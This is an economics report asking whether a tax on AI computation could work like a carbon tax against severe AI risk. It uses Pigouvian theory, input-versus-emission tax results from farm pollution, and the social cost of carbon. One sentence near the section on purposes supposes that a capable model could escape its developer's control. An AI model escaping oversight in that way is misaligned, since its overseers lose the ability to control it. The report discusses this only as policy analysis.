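# Taxing compute as a stand-in for AI risk, compared with taxing tonnes of carbon dioxide

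## What a compute tax is and what it might be meant to correct

A compute tax is a tax on the computation used for artificial intelligence (AI). A government could charge it on the computation itself or on something closely tied to it, such as chips, electricity or hours of computer time. The idea grew out of the robot tax that Bill Gates proposed in 2017, and American politicians took it up seriously in 2026. By June, their plans ranged from a tax on the text that AI systems produce to an excise tax on the energy that data centers use (Bramwell, *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*, 2026).

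Most of these plans have little to do with danger, but a smaller group of writers treats computation the way economists treat carbon dioxide. A carbon tax charges emitters for each tonne they release, because each tonne harms other people and emitters would otherwise pay nothing for that harm. Perhaps a charge on each unit of computation could do the same for the severe harms that powerful AI systems might cause. Whether it could depends on how closely the amount of computation corresponds to the harm, which can be judged with tools from a branch of economics about a century old.

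### Harm to third parties, and what to charge for

When a cloth mill burns coal and its soot falls on the next town, the townspeople pay the laundry and doctors' bills, and none of that cost appears in the mill's accounts. Economists call such a cost an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) defines it as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. Arthur Pigou, the English economist who worked out the remedy in 1920, used factory smoke as one of his examples.

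His remedy is a tax equal to marginal damage, the harm to others from one more unit of an activity. This is called a Pigouvian tax. Suppose one more tonne of coal does $30 of damage to the town and adds $5 to the mill's profits. Without a tax, the mill will burn it, leaving mill and town together $25 worse off. A tax of $30 a tonne prevents this. The mill will still burn a tonne that earns it $50, and it should, because the gain is larger than the harm.

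Let B(x) be the mill's profit from burning x tonnes before tax, and D(x) the damage to the town. Without a tax, the mill burns more until another tonne adds nothing to its profit, where B′(x) = 0. Profit minus damage is greatest at x*, where B′(x*) = D′(x*). A tax of t per tonne makes the mill stop where B′(x) = t, so the right rate is t = D′(x*).

A tax base is the quantity on which a tax is charged, and the mill could be taxed on its soot, its coal or its cloth. Under a charge per kilogram of soot (an emission tax), the mill can burn less coal, buy cleaner coal or fit a filter, and it will pick whichever costs least. Under a charge on coal (an input tax), fitting a filter doesn't reduce the tax. Under a charge on cloth (an output tax), using less coal doesn't reduce it either, and the mill can lower its bill only by weaving less. Governments still tax inputs and outputs because they can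 weigh coal and count bolts of cloth far more easily than they can measure soot. A measurable quantity used as a substitute for the harm is called a proxy. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on a poor proxy misses some harmful activity and falls on some useful activity.

### Counting computation

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Before anyone uses a model, its developer trains it by running very large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it performs well. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute. Running the finished model is called inference, and every question a user asks it uses inference compute.

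Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that training the most advanced models in January 2026 took close to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP). They estimate that an average chatbot exchange takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, assuming a model with 500 billion parameters and a combined 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) of question and answer. One large training run therefore uses as much compute as 1.25 trillion exchanges, or about 500 days of OpenAI's traffic at the roughly 2.5 billion prompts a day they cite. The estimate for answering prompts, or inference, is probably low, because models that reason at length before replying use more compute. Either way, training and inference both use too much compute for a tax designer to ignore.

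For AI, the input comparable to coal is computation, along with the chips and electricity behind it. The output is whatever the company sells, whether it bills by the token or by the month. The counterpart to soot is harm to people who neither built nor bought the model. That harm may come long after training, or never, and nobody has a way to measure it.

### Four purposes

People propose taxes on compute for at least four reasons, and they often run them together.

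The commonest is revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, as Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out, so a company that replaces its staff with software shrinks the base. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, partly for this reason. Opponents doubt that there is a hole to fill. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published in June 2026 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calculates that labor's share of income would have to drop five percentage points in a single year before revenue fell. (That is a test of whether revenue shrinks outright. Whether it keeps up with the need for spending is a different matter.)

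Others want to slow job loss. The economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation, and on this view the purpose of the tax is to make computing more expensive. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters of the tax into two groups, those who want to slow AI down and those who want to replace lost revenue.

A separate complaint comes from the neighbors of data centers, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run AI. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio utility, AEP Ohio, that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data-center demand. Neighbors also complain about the water used for cooling. These harms are textbook externalities, and a tax on electricity or water could make the data centers pay for them.

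This report is about the remaining purpose, reducing severe AI risk. The worry is that a very capable model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape its developer's control, and that most of the victims would have had no part in the decision to build the model. The tax literature mostly leaves this risk out. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among AI's externalities but design their taxes mainly for jobs and data centers. Irwin and colleagues present token taxes as a response to economic risks rather than the capability risks that safety researchers usually study. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), the most careful economic treatment of AI taxes, sets existential risk aside in its first footnote and concentrates on raising money.

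So this literature's verdicts on compute taxes usually concern some purpose other than AI risk, and they may not carry over. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* names energy, chips and compute time as the most practical things to tax, and adds that the tax's structure should depend on what governments want to achieve. Even within the electricity problem, Faivre and Cen show that a tax on power consumed gives data centers a reason to use less, while a tax on capacity reserved gives them a reason to keep their demand steady.

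A tax base that suits one purpose can be a poor fit for another. Electricity use is a good base for charging data centers for the strain they put on the grid, because a given load causes the same strain whether the machines are drafting emails or designing pathogens. It is a poor base for taxing severe risk, which depends on what the machines are doing. Similarly, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI services when consumers buy them and exempting business uses and AI development. This is sensible for raising revenue, but a tax designed this way to reduce risk would exempt the training run, the step that produces a dangerous capability.

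What counts as success also depends on the tax's purpose. A treasury raising revenue wants a tax base that doesn't shrink much when taxed, whereas a corrective tax succeeds if it reduces the harm, even if receipts fall too. Where the harm occurs also matters. If a data center moves from Ohio to somewhere with spare power, that solves the problem for Ohio's electricity ratepayers, but moving a dangerous training run out of Ohio doesn't make it less dangerous.

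### The production-efficiency objection

The best-known argument against a compute tax rests on a 1971 theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* considers a government that cannot send each citizen a fixed bill tailored to his or her circumstances, so every tax it can use distorts somebody's choices. The paper proves that the best set of such taxes still leaves production efficient. Taxes should therefore fall on what consumers buy and not interfere with how firms make it.

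Firms in the model compete, and doubling their inputs doubles their output, so they earn no pure profit. If the government taxes something that one firm sells to another (an intermediate good), firms have no profit from which to pay the tax, so they pass it on in the prices of final goods. Taxing those final goods directly would raise the same money with no greater change in their prices, and firms would still choose the cheapest method of production.

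Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. A 20 percent compute tax raises the cost of computing to $120, so the company switches to laboratory work. The screening now uses $110 of resources instead of $100, and the treasury collects nothing from the switch. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without causing the switch.

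In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht applies this reasoning to compute. He argues that compute is becoming an input to everything from weather forecasting to fraud detection, so taxing it raises the cost of all those uses. Korinek and Lockwood agree when the tax is meant to raise revenue. They class compute as capital that people can build more of, and would mostly save compute taxes for a distant stage in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and absorb much of it themselves. In a shorter piece, Brookings' *Future tax policy*, they compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". ITIF argues, with less theory, that a compute tax would raise costs, slow AI adoption by small firms, and send investment to places like Brazil, Mexico or the United Arab Emirates.

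This is a strong argument about revenue, but it does not rule out a tax that corrects a harm, because Diamond and Mirrlees assume that producers and consumers interact only through market transactions. Neither soot that drifts from a mill to a town nor a pandemic that starts with a model's advice is a market transaction. They discuss externalities briefly, but only those that consumers impose on one another. Korinek and Lockwood list taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of tax theory and note that it can increase efficiency.

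If the drug company's $100 of computing also does $30 of harm to outsiders, the computing's true cost is $130, and the laboratory, at $110, is the better choice. A $30 tax on the computing leads the company to choose the laboratory, and so removes a distortion that existed before the tax.

Albrecht accepts Pigou's rule in his Economic Forces piece but points out that it works in both directions. If computing brings benefits that its buyers do not capture, such as later inventions by other firms, the right tax could be negative, meaning a subsidy. He also distrusts externality arguments in general, because anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or that it is going to kill us. That is a fair complaint about the evidence for the size of D′, which the theorem does not determine. ITIF does not discuss severe risk, but its point about relocation still applies, because moving a run abroad to avoid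 the tax does not remove its risk.

This reply holds only when the computing harms outsiders. If the drug company's computing does no such harm, the $30 tax pushes the company to use the laboratory instead without preventing any harm, which is the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees describe. A tax per FLOP charges harmful and harmless computing at the same rate, so the objection still applies to the harmless computing.

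### The comparison with carbon

Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026, makes the most direct comparison between carbon and compute. The views are his own, not the Forum's. He starts with the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. It issued too many permits and prices crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have now fallen by roughly 47 percent. Christoph argues that carbon markets worked because regulators found something they could measure. He thinks AI has an even better measure, since cloud companies already track their customers' use of AI chips by the hour.

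Christoph proposes permits rather than a tax. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available to them, and let developers trade permits denominated in compute. The regulator would set the quantity of compute and the market would set the price, the reverse of a tax. Either way, developers face a price on each unit of compute, so using compute as the base raises the same problem.

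The scheme is distinctive because its permits are risk-weighted. Independent evaluators would judge a developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and their findings would help determine a multiplier. If a run uses C FLOP and its multiplier is m, the developer would need permits for m × C FLOP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A careful developer with a multiplier of one half would need permits for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A careless one with a multiplier of two would need permits for 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and so would pay four times as much for the same amount of compute.

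"Compute is not harm," Christoph writes, and he would keep evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications alongside the permits. But the multiplier matters more than he acknowledges. He recommends compute because regulators can count it without subjectively rating what a model can do. The multiplier requires those ratings again, and in the example it changes the bill by a factor of four. If evaluators could set the multiplier accurately, it would account for most of the link between the charge and the harm. Otherwise, the charge would again depend on raw compute.

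Two other examples show that how well the carbon comparison fits depends on the harm being addressed. Bornstein and Bedi also want cap-and-trade for AI computation, but their aims are to lower emissions and give universities and small companies a better chance. Much of the harm they have in mind is carbon emissions, so the analogy is nearly literal. The Reason Foundation grants that a compute tax meant to slow AI would work the way taxes on cigarettes and carbon do, but rejects it because it would also hit medical research and translation. The foundation is discussing job loss, but its objection is also relevant to severe risk, because most computation endangers nobody.

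It helps if the thing being taxed is easy to count. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a skeptic of token taxes who says that if you can't identify the base of a tax, "you're in trouble". But being easy to count isn't enough. Steel is easy to weigh, yet taxing every tonne of it would be a poor way to reduce knife crime. What else must be true of a quantity for a tax on it to work as a tax on harm?

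## When a tax on an input can replace a tax on the harm

Taxes on inputs can replace a tax on the harm if the government can tax every input that affects the harm, and no single input has to meet any further condition. Economists proved this while working on pollution from farms. When a factory pours waste into a river through a pipe, an inspector can put a meter on the pipe. Nitrate from fertilizer seeps down through an entire field, which is too expensive to meter. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service concluded the same about farm runoff in general, and found no federal incentive program based on runoff. So economists asked whether taxes on what goes into a field could replace a tax on what comes out.

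### Taxing every input

Suppose a farm uses inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as fertilizer, water and labor. It grows f(x) tonnes of lettuce, which it sells at a price p per tonne. It also leaches g(x) kilograms of nitrate, and each kilogram does d dollars of damage to the people who drink the groundwater. Let fᵢ and gᵢ be the extra lettuce and nitrate from one more unit of input i, and let wᵢ be the price of that unit.

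Under an emission tax of d per kilogram, the farmer picks the inputs that make p·f(x) − w₁x₁ − … − wₙxₙ − d·g(x) as large as possible. She stops adding input i when

p·fᵢ = wᵢ + d·gᵢ.

Now replace the emission tax with a tax of tᵢ on each unit of input i. She stops when

p·fᵢ = wᵢ + tᵢ.

If the government sets tᵢ = d·gᵢ, with gᵢ calculated at the input levels that the emission tax would have produced, these conditions are identical for every input. The farmer makes the same choices as under the emission tax, and nobody has to measure nitrate. In *Second-Best Tax Policies to Reduce Nonpoint Source Pollution* (1996), Larson, Helfand and House credit the result to Holtermann and to Griffin and Bromley, who published *Agricultural Runoff as a Nonpoint Externality* in 1982.

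Some inputs reduce harm, so their gᵢ is negative and the "tax" on them is a subsidy. The subsidy is necessary because farmers who ignore the damage use too little of the inputs that prevent pollution and too much of those that pollute, as USDA Economic Research Service's *Economics of Water Quality Protection* explains.

The cloth mill shows how the pieces fit. Say each tonne of coal makes 10 kilograms of soot and each kilogram does $3 of damage, which gives the $30 a tonne used earlier. A filter bag costs $50 and catches 40 kilograms, and the mill has room for ten. The rule calls for a tax of $30 on each tonne of coal and a subsidy of $120 on each bag. A mill that burns 100 tonnes and fits all ten bags releases 600 kilograms of soot, so an emission tax would cost it $1,800. The coal tax costs it $3,000 and the subsidy returns $1,200, which again comes to $1,800. (The two bills match because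 soot here is a straight-line function of coal and bags. With a curved g, the incentives match but the bills may not.)

The government has to know a lot to do this. Larson and colleagues point out that it must observe every user's inputs at little or no cost, and it must know g. Even a simple g can be awkward. For lettuce in California's Salinas Valley, they fitted a formula to 756 runs of a crop simulation:

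nitrate = β₀ + β₁N + β₂W + β₃NW,

where N is nitrogen and W is water. The right tax on nitrogen is therefore d(β₁ + β₃W), which depends on how much water the farmer is going to use. To set it in advance, the government must predict her watering, and for that it needs to know something about her profits.

Griffin and Bromley assumed that the government can calculate a farm's runoff, g(x), from its inputs. According to Smith and Tomasi's summary of their result in *Multiple Agents, and Agricultural Nonpoint-Source Water Pollution Control Policies* (1999), four policies then work equally well: a tax on inputs, a tax on runoff estimated from inputs, and a limit on either. Even without knowing the farm's profits, the government can charge the farmer d·g(x), which is effectively the emission tax. Smith and Tomasi also allow the damage from one farm to depend on what its neighbors do. They prove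 that taxes on inputs or on estimated runoff can still, in principle, lead farmers to make the right choices, even if only the farmer knows how profitable the farm is. Their proof uses curved tax schedules instead of flat rates and assumes that running the scheme costs nothing.

### Taxing only one

Many inputs leave no record, a problem John Braden and Kathleen Segerson discuss in *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a set of workshop papers from the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists. An agency can find out how much pesticide a farmer buys and which crops he grows. But the pollution also depends on how carefully he prepares the pesticide and on when and how close to the stream he sprays. To tax those things, the agency would have to watch the farm constantly.

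In their model, the agency can tax one harmful input, X, but not the other, Y. A tax on X equal to its marginal damage leads the farmer to choose the right amount of X, given the Y he is using. But he pays no tax on Y, so he uses too much of it.

Protective inputs have the opposite problem. If the government taxes coal at $30 a tonne and does nothing about filters, a filter bag costs the mill $50 and saves it nothing, so the mill buys none. For each missing bag, the town loses $120 and the mill saves $50, leaving them $70 worse off together, or $700 for all ten bags.

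It can get worse, because people replace what the government taxes with something else. Suppose the mill can also burn peat, which the government does not tax, and that for each tonne of coal it gives up it burns half a tonne more peat. If a tonne of peat makes 16 kilograms of soot, giving up a tonne of coal removes 10 kilograms and adds 8. The tax on coal should then be only $6, the damage from the 2 kilograms actually avoided. In general, the best tax on input 1 alone is

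t₁ = d(g₁ + g₂·Δx₂/Δx₁ + … + gₙ·Δxₙ/Δx₁),

where Δxⱼ/Δx₁ is how much the use of input j changes for each unit change in input 1. If the peat made 24 kilograms a tonne, the coal tax would increase the soot. Larson and colleagues warn of this possibility in a footnote, though in their own lettuce simulations a tax on water alone lost little compared with taxes on water and nitrogen together.

A bit of accounting separates the reductions in harm that an input tax pays for from those it doesn't. Write harm as H = h·x, where x is the amount of the input and h is the harm per unit. If a user goes from h₀ and x₀ to h₁ and x₁, then

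H₁ − H₀ = h₀(x₁ − x₀) + x₁(h₁ − h₀).

The h₀ term is the harm avoided by using less, and the x₁ term is the harm avoided by making each remaining unit less harmful. Say the mill cuts its coal from 100 tonnes to 80 and its soot from 10 kilograms a tonne to 6. Soot falls from 1,000 kilograms to 480, with 200 kilograms of the reduction coming from burning less coal and 320 from burning it more cleanly. An emission tax of $3 a kilogram would save the mill $1,560 for both changes. A coal tax of $30 a tonne would save it $600, all for burning less. The coal tax gives the mill no reason to burn more cleanly, even though doing so is worth $960 to the town.

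This matters more the more easily users can change h. If there were no filters and all coal were equally sooty, a coal tax would work as well as a soot tax. If a cheap filter could catch nearly all the soot, installing it would be the best remedy, but a coal tax would give the mill no reason to do so and would lead it to produce less instead.

Under an output tax, like the earlier charge on cloth, a firm can lower its tax bill only by producing less. Spulber (1985) shows that this weakness remains even when a fixed payment to each firm leads to the right number of firms, each of the right size.

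### One rate for many users

The examples so far have each involved one farm or one mill, but governments usually set a single rate for all users, even when their harm per unit of input differs. What should that rate be?

Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, answers this for congested facilities such as roads. (This is the Peter Diamond of the production-efficiency theorem.) Suppose user i does hᵢ of harm per unit and cuts back by bᵢ units when the tax goes up by a dollar. Each unit given up spares other people hᵢ. It also costs the user something, because a user who was just willing to pay the tax on that unit must have valued it at t more than its price before tax. Raising the rate slightly therefore brings a net gain of bᵢ(hᵢ − t) from each user. The best rate is the one at which these gains sum to zero:

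t* = (b₁h₁ + … + bₙhₙ) / (b₁ + … + bₙ).

The tax rate is an average of the users' marginal damages, weighted by how strongly each user responds to the tax. If two users do $1 and $9 of harm per unit and respond equally, the rate is $5. If the more harmful user responds three times as strongly as the other, the rate is $7, and if the less harmful user does, it is $3. A user who never changes his behavior doesn't affect the rate, however much harm he does, because no tax would reduce that harm.

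A gallon of gasoline burned in an old car can emit far more local air pollution than a gallon burned in a new one. NBER's *Gasoline Taxation and Air Pollution* (2013) describes a study of California vehicles from 1998 to 2008, in which drivers of dirtier vehicles cut back substantially more when fuel prices rose. Accounting for this raised the estimated health benefits of a gasoline tax by 90 percent. Diamond's weights strengthened the case for the tax here, but they would weaken it if the dangerous users were also the determined ones, because a uniform tax would then mostly drive away everyone else.

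The rule holds when each person's demand depends only on the price. Otherwise it can fail badly, as Diamond shows with a two-driver example that Struyven (2012) works through in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*. One driver responds to the toll and the other to congestion. For each unit of driving the first gives up, the second adds 0.3 of a unit because the road is emptier. A unit of the second driver's traffic does a little over three times as much net harm as a unit of the first's. The two changes therefore cancel, and the best toll is zero even though the drivers still harm each other.

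### How much a uniform tax captures

Even the best uniform rate is wrong for almost everyone. With a few assumptions, it is possible to work out how much that costs.

Suppose each extra dollar of tax per unit makes every user cut back by b units, whatever the tax already is. The ideal tax would charge each user hᵢ, the harm done by each unit he uses. If he pays t instead, he uses b·|t − hᵢ| units too many or too few. The loss per unit rises steadily from zero, at the unit whose benefit to him equals its harm, to |t − hᵢ|. The total loss is therefore the area of a triangle, ½b(t − hᵢ)².

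Let μ be the average of the hᵢ and σ their standard deviation, and let there be n users. With no tax, the total loss is ½b times the sum of hᵢ², which equals ½bn(μ² + σ²). That is also the most any set of taxes could gain. With a uniform tax at the best rate, t = μ, the remaining loss is ½bnσ². The uniform tax therefore gains ½bnμ², and its share of the ideal gain is

μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + CV²),

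where CV, the coefficient of variation, is σ divided by μ.

In the earlier example, two users do $1 and $9 of harm per unit. If b is one, their losses without a tax are $0.50 and $40.50, or $41 in total. A tax of $5 per unit is wrong by $4 for each user and leaves a loss of $8 apiece, so it gains $25 of a possible $41, or 61 percent. (The formula gives the same answer, since σ is 4, CV is 0.8, and 1/1.64 is 0.61.) All of the gain comes from the more harmful user. The loss from the other user rises from $0.50 to $8 because he pays $5 per unit for $1 of harm.

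Suppose 99 users do no harm and one does $100 of harm per unit, and all of them start with well over 100 units. The average harm across users is $1 per unit, so the best uniform tax is $1 per unit. The ideal gain is $5,000, all of it from making the dangerous user cut back by 100 units. The $1 tax makes every user cut back by one unit, including the 99 who do no harm. The net gain is $50, or 1 percent of the ideal.

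Raising the rate doesn't help, because on these assumptions any uniform tax above $2, twice the average harm, does worse than no tax. A tax of $100 would be exactly right for the dangerous user, but it would make the total loss 99 times what it is with no tax. If almost all computing is harmless, a uniform rate low enough to spare it barely reduces harmful use. This calculation quantifies the Reason Foundation's complaint that a compute tax would also hit medical research and translation.

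The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Each user's harm per unit stays the same whatever the tax. The formula therefore leaves out filters and other ways of lowering h. If users have such options, an emission tax gains more than the "ideal" used here, and the true share is lower.
- Responses follow straight lines with equal slopes, the input's price before tax doesn't change, and no user's choice affects another's.
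- The government knows the average harm. Collecting the tax costs nothing, and a dollar is worth the same to the treasury as to the user.

Unequal slopes are easy to handle by calculating μ and σ with Diamond's weights. If the $9 user responds three times as strongly as the $1 user, the share rises from 61 to 80 percent. If the $1 user responds three times as strongly instead, it falls to 43 percent. Changes in market prices are harder to handle. In *Uniform and Non-Uniform Second-Best Input Taxes*, Claassen and Horan (2001) simulated farm input taxes large enough to move prices. Their best uniform rate was considerably higher than any of the rates tailored to sub-regions, so it could not have been an average of them.

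*The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018) estimates that the best uniform gasoline tax removes less than a third of the loss from vehicle pollution. If all cars' fuel use responds equally to the tax, the formula gives a share that low when CV is above about 1.4. Gasoline is easy to measure because it is sold through pumps, but the tax does poorly because cars differ so much in how much they pollute per gallon.

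### Reading the loss from a regression

A proxy is more useful when it carries some information about who does more harm. The government can then charge higher rates where the proxy is higher, instead of charging everyone the average. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, found a simple way to measure how much this helps. (The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 2020.)

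They treat the tax on each product as a prediction of its harm, so the error is the gap between the two. They plot the harm from each product against whatever the government can tax, and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The triangles above show that the economic loss also grows with the square of the error, so under similar assumptions the fitted line is the best available tax schedule. This holds even if the products are substitutes for one another, as long as close substitutes don't tend to have similar tax errors.

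The R² of the regression, the fraction of the variation in harm that the line accounts for, then has an economic meaning. It is the share of the ideal gain that the tax achieves, starting from a uniform tax at the average rate. Starting from no tax, the share works out as

(1 + R²·CV²) / (1 + CV²).

When R² is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. In the case with one dangerous user in a hundred, a proxy with an R² of one-half would raise the share from 1 percent to about 50 percent. When harm is concentrated in a few users, the share depends almost entirely on being able to identify them.

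Jacobsen and colleagues tested how well American fuel-economy rules stand in for a tax on cars' carbon dioxide emissions. The rules work like a tax on the gallons a car burns per mile, but a car's lifetime emissions also depend on how far it travels before it is scrapped. If all models lasted equally long, fuel-economy ratings would fully predict lifetime emissions. Among models from 1988 to 1992, each with at least 200 scrapped vehicles in the data, lifetime mileage differed widely, and the ratings explained only 29% of the variation in lifetime emissions (an R² of 0.29). The researchers conclude that the rules achieve between a quarter and a third of the gains from a policy that also accounted for longevity. The estimate held when they relaxed their assumptions about which cars buyers treat as substitutes.

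They also looked at errors in the ratings themselves. The fuel-economy rules still relied on a laboratory test from 1978, although the government had introduced a more realistic one for consumers in 2008. Regressing the new ratings on the old gave an R² above 0.97, so using the outdated test weakens the policy very little, provided that regulators correct for its average bias. The policy lacks information about how far each car is driven, which a better test of gallons per mile would not supply.

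A regression like this requires measurements of the harm, at least for a sample of products. Random errors in those measurements lower R² and make the tax look worse than it is. Economists can measure the carbon dioxide from scrapped cars, but there is no such sample of AI catastrophes, so for severe AI risk the formulas can only show what different guesses about harm would imply.

### Five tests of a proxy

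These results give five tests for judging whether a quantity can stand in for a harm.

1. Can the government measure it, for every user, at reasonable cost? This can count in a proxy's favor even where a direct tax is possible. *Emission versus Input Taxes for Diffuse Nitrate Pollution Control in the Presence of Transaction Costs* reports a model of an English river catchment in which an input tax was more efficient than an emission tax over a range of pollution limits, once the costs of running each scheme were included.

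2. Is harm proportional to it? A user's thousandth unit should do about as much harm as the first. If small amounts are harmless and large amounts are disastrous, a flat rate charges too much for the former and too little for the latter. A rate that rises with use would fit better, but only if the government knows where the harm begins.

3. Does a unit do the same harm whoever uses it? A uniform tax captures 80 percent of the ideal gain when CV is 0.5, half when it is 1, and a tenth when it is 3.

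4. Is harm per unit stable over time? Suppose the government sets the right rate and then leaves it alone. On the straight-line assumptions, if harm per unit doubles, the old rate still achieves 75 percent of the possible gain, and if it rises tenfold, 19 percent. If harm per unit falls by half, the old rate achieves nothing, and if it falls further, the tax does more damage than good.

5. Are users without any important way to change the harm while their use of the input stays the same? A filter is the obvious example, and a subsidy for filters might make up for what the coal tax misses. But harm per unit can also go up. A mill that pays by the tonne has a reason to buy whichever coal gives the most heat per tonne, and it has no reason to care if that coal is also the sootiest.

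## Why a tonne of carbon dioxide is a good quantity to tax

Carbon dioxide does well on all five tests, and best on whether a unit does the same harm whoever uses it. The gas stays in the air so long that winds spread it around the whole planet before it has done most of its damage. A tonne from an Ohio steelworks therefore warms the world as much as a tonne from motorbikes in Hanoi.

*Geographically resolved social cost of anthropogenic emissions* (Burney, Persad and colleagues, 2022) points out that economists who estimate climate damage rely on carbon dioxide mixing well in the atmosphere. According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers common doubts about climate research, the gas mixes well enough that measurements from one observatory, on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, can represent the whole world's carbon dioxide level.

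Burney and colleagues studied aerosols, fine particles such as soot that often come from the same chimneys as carbon dioxide but drop out of the air much sooner. In a climate model, they released the same amount of particles from each of eight regions in turn. Particles from Europe caused four times as many infant deaths outside Europe as inside it. The damage to infant survival, crops and economic growth differed more than tenfold depending on which region emitted the particles, so no single tax per tonne could be right for all eight.

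Ignoring where a pollutant is emitted can even increase the damage. According to the economist Wolfram Schlenker, when American power companies traded permits for nitrogen oxides, which do much of their harm near the source, the trades moved pollution toward places where each unit did more damage. Trading carbon dioxide permits between the same places would have left the climate damage unchanged.

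One small qualification is that carbon dioxide can affect health near where it is emitted. The New Republic's *Is All CO2 Created Equal?* describes a study by Marc Jacobson of Stanford, who looked at the domes of carbon dioxide that form over cities and can worsen the air there. This local effect doesn't change how much a tonne warms the planet. Mixing also doesn't spread the damage evenly. Poor tropical countries suffer more than their share of the damage from a tonne, but the amount they suffer doesn't depend on who emitted it.

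### The social cost of carbon

To set the tax, a government needs to know the damage from one more tonne, which climate economists call the social cost of carbon. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) calculates it in four stages. The agency starts with projections of population, income and emissions to the year 2300, taken from the research group Resources for the Future. A climate model uses the emissions to calculate temperatures with and without an extra pulse of carbon dioxide, and the difference is the warming due to the pulse. Damage functions then put a dollar value on the damage from that warming in each later year. Finally, the agency discounts the later dollars, because people generally value a dollar in the future less than a dollar now.

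If the pulse is q tonnes, Lₜ is the extra damage t years later, and r is the discount rate, then with a constant rate

social cost = (L₀ + L₁/(1 + r) + L₂/(1 + r)² + …) / q.

The estimated social cost of a tonne depends heavily on the discount rate, because much of the damage is far off. At 1.5 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $23 today, and at 2.5 percent, about $8.50. EPA uses rates that start near 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent and change over time, which give social costs of $340, $190 and $120 respectively for a tonne emitted in 2020. EPA thinks all three estimates are probably too low, because they leave out most damage from extreme weather and from crossing tipping points, among other things.

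Other estimates vary more widely. *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, from Resources for the Future (RFF), gives a central figure of $185. This isn't an independent check, because EPA used RFF's projections and took one of its three damage functions from RFF's model. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports that a team raised another model's estimate from $51 to $97 by adding damage to corals, fisheries, mangroves and ports.

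The damage from a tonne also depends on what everyone else emits. Each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last, so a tonne does more harm when the air already holds a lot of carbon, as Legal Planet's *A Case of Reverse Causation?* (2015) explains. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, an article about a 2026 review of climate science, gives one model's figures for 2025 as $194 a tonne if governments adopt efficient climate policies and $437 if they carry on as before.

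This is compatible with the test of proportionality, because a tax only needs each emitter's harm to be proportional to its emissions. Fossil fuels and cement produced 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the same article. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year accounts for about one ten-thousandth of that. Its last tonne does practically the same damage as its first, so a flat rate suits it.

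The cost rises slowly, too. In constant dollars, EPA's middle estimate goes from $190 for 2020 to $230 for 2030, or about 2 percent a year, and reaches $310 for 2050. On the straight-line assumptions used earlier, a government that set the right rate in 2020 and then adjusted it only for inflation would still get 97 percent of the possible gain in 2030 and 85 percent in 2050.

### Uncertain, but the same for every tonne

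Official American estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide have changed much faster than the harm itself. They went from $42 under President Obama to less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden, according to the reporter Lisa Friedman. Much of the drop came from choices about which damage to count and how heavily to discount future damage. According to the EPA, the first Trump administration tried to include only damage within the United States, and used discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, $100 of damage a century from now counts as 12 cents today.

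The federal government now has no standard figure. Trump disbanded the group of agencies that maintained it, and in May 2025 a White House official told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on emissions in nearly all cases (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*). In February 2026, Trump also revoked the endangerment finding, the 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten health, which required the government to regulate them. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*) expected several legal challenges.

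Clark drops the estimates because he considers them too uncertain. He lists eight sources of uncertainty, including future economic growth, the discount rate, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Most scientists would reject that last doubt, but the others are real. All of them concern how much damage a tonne does, and none is a reason to think that one emitter's tonne does more damage than another's.

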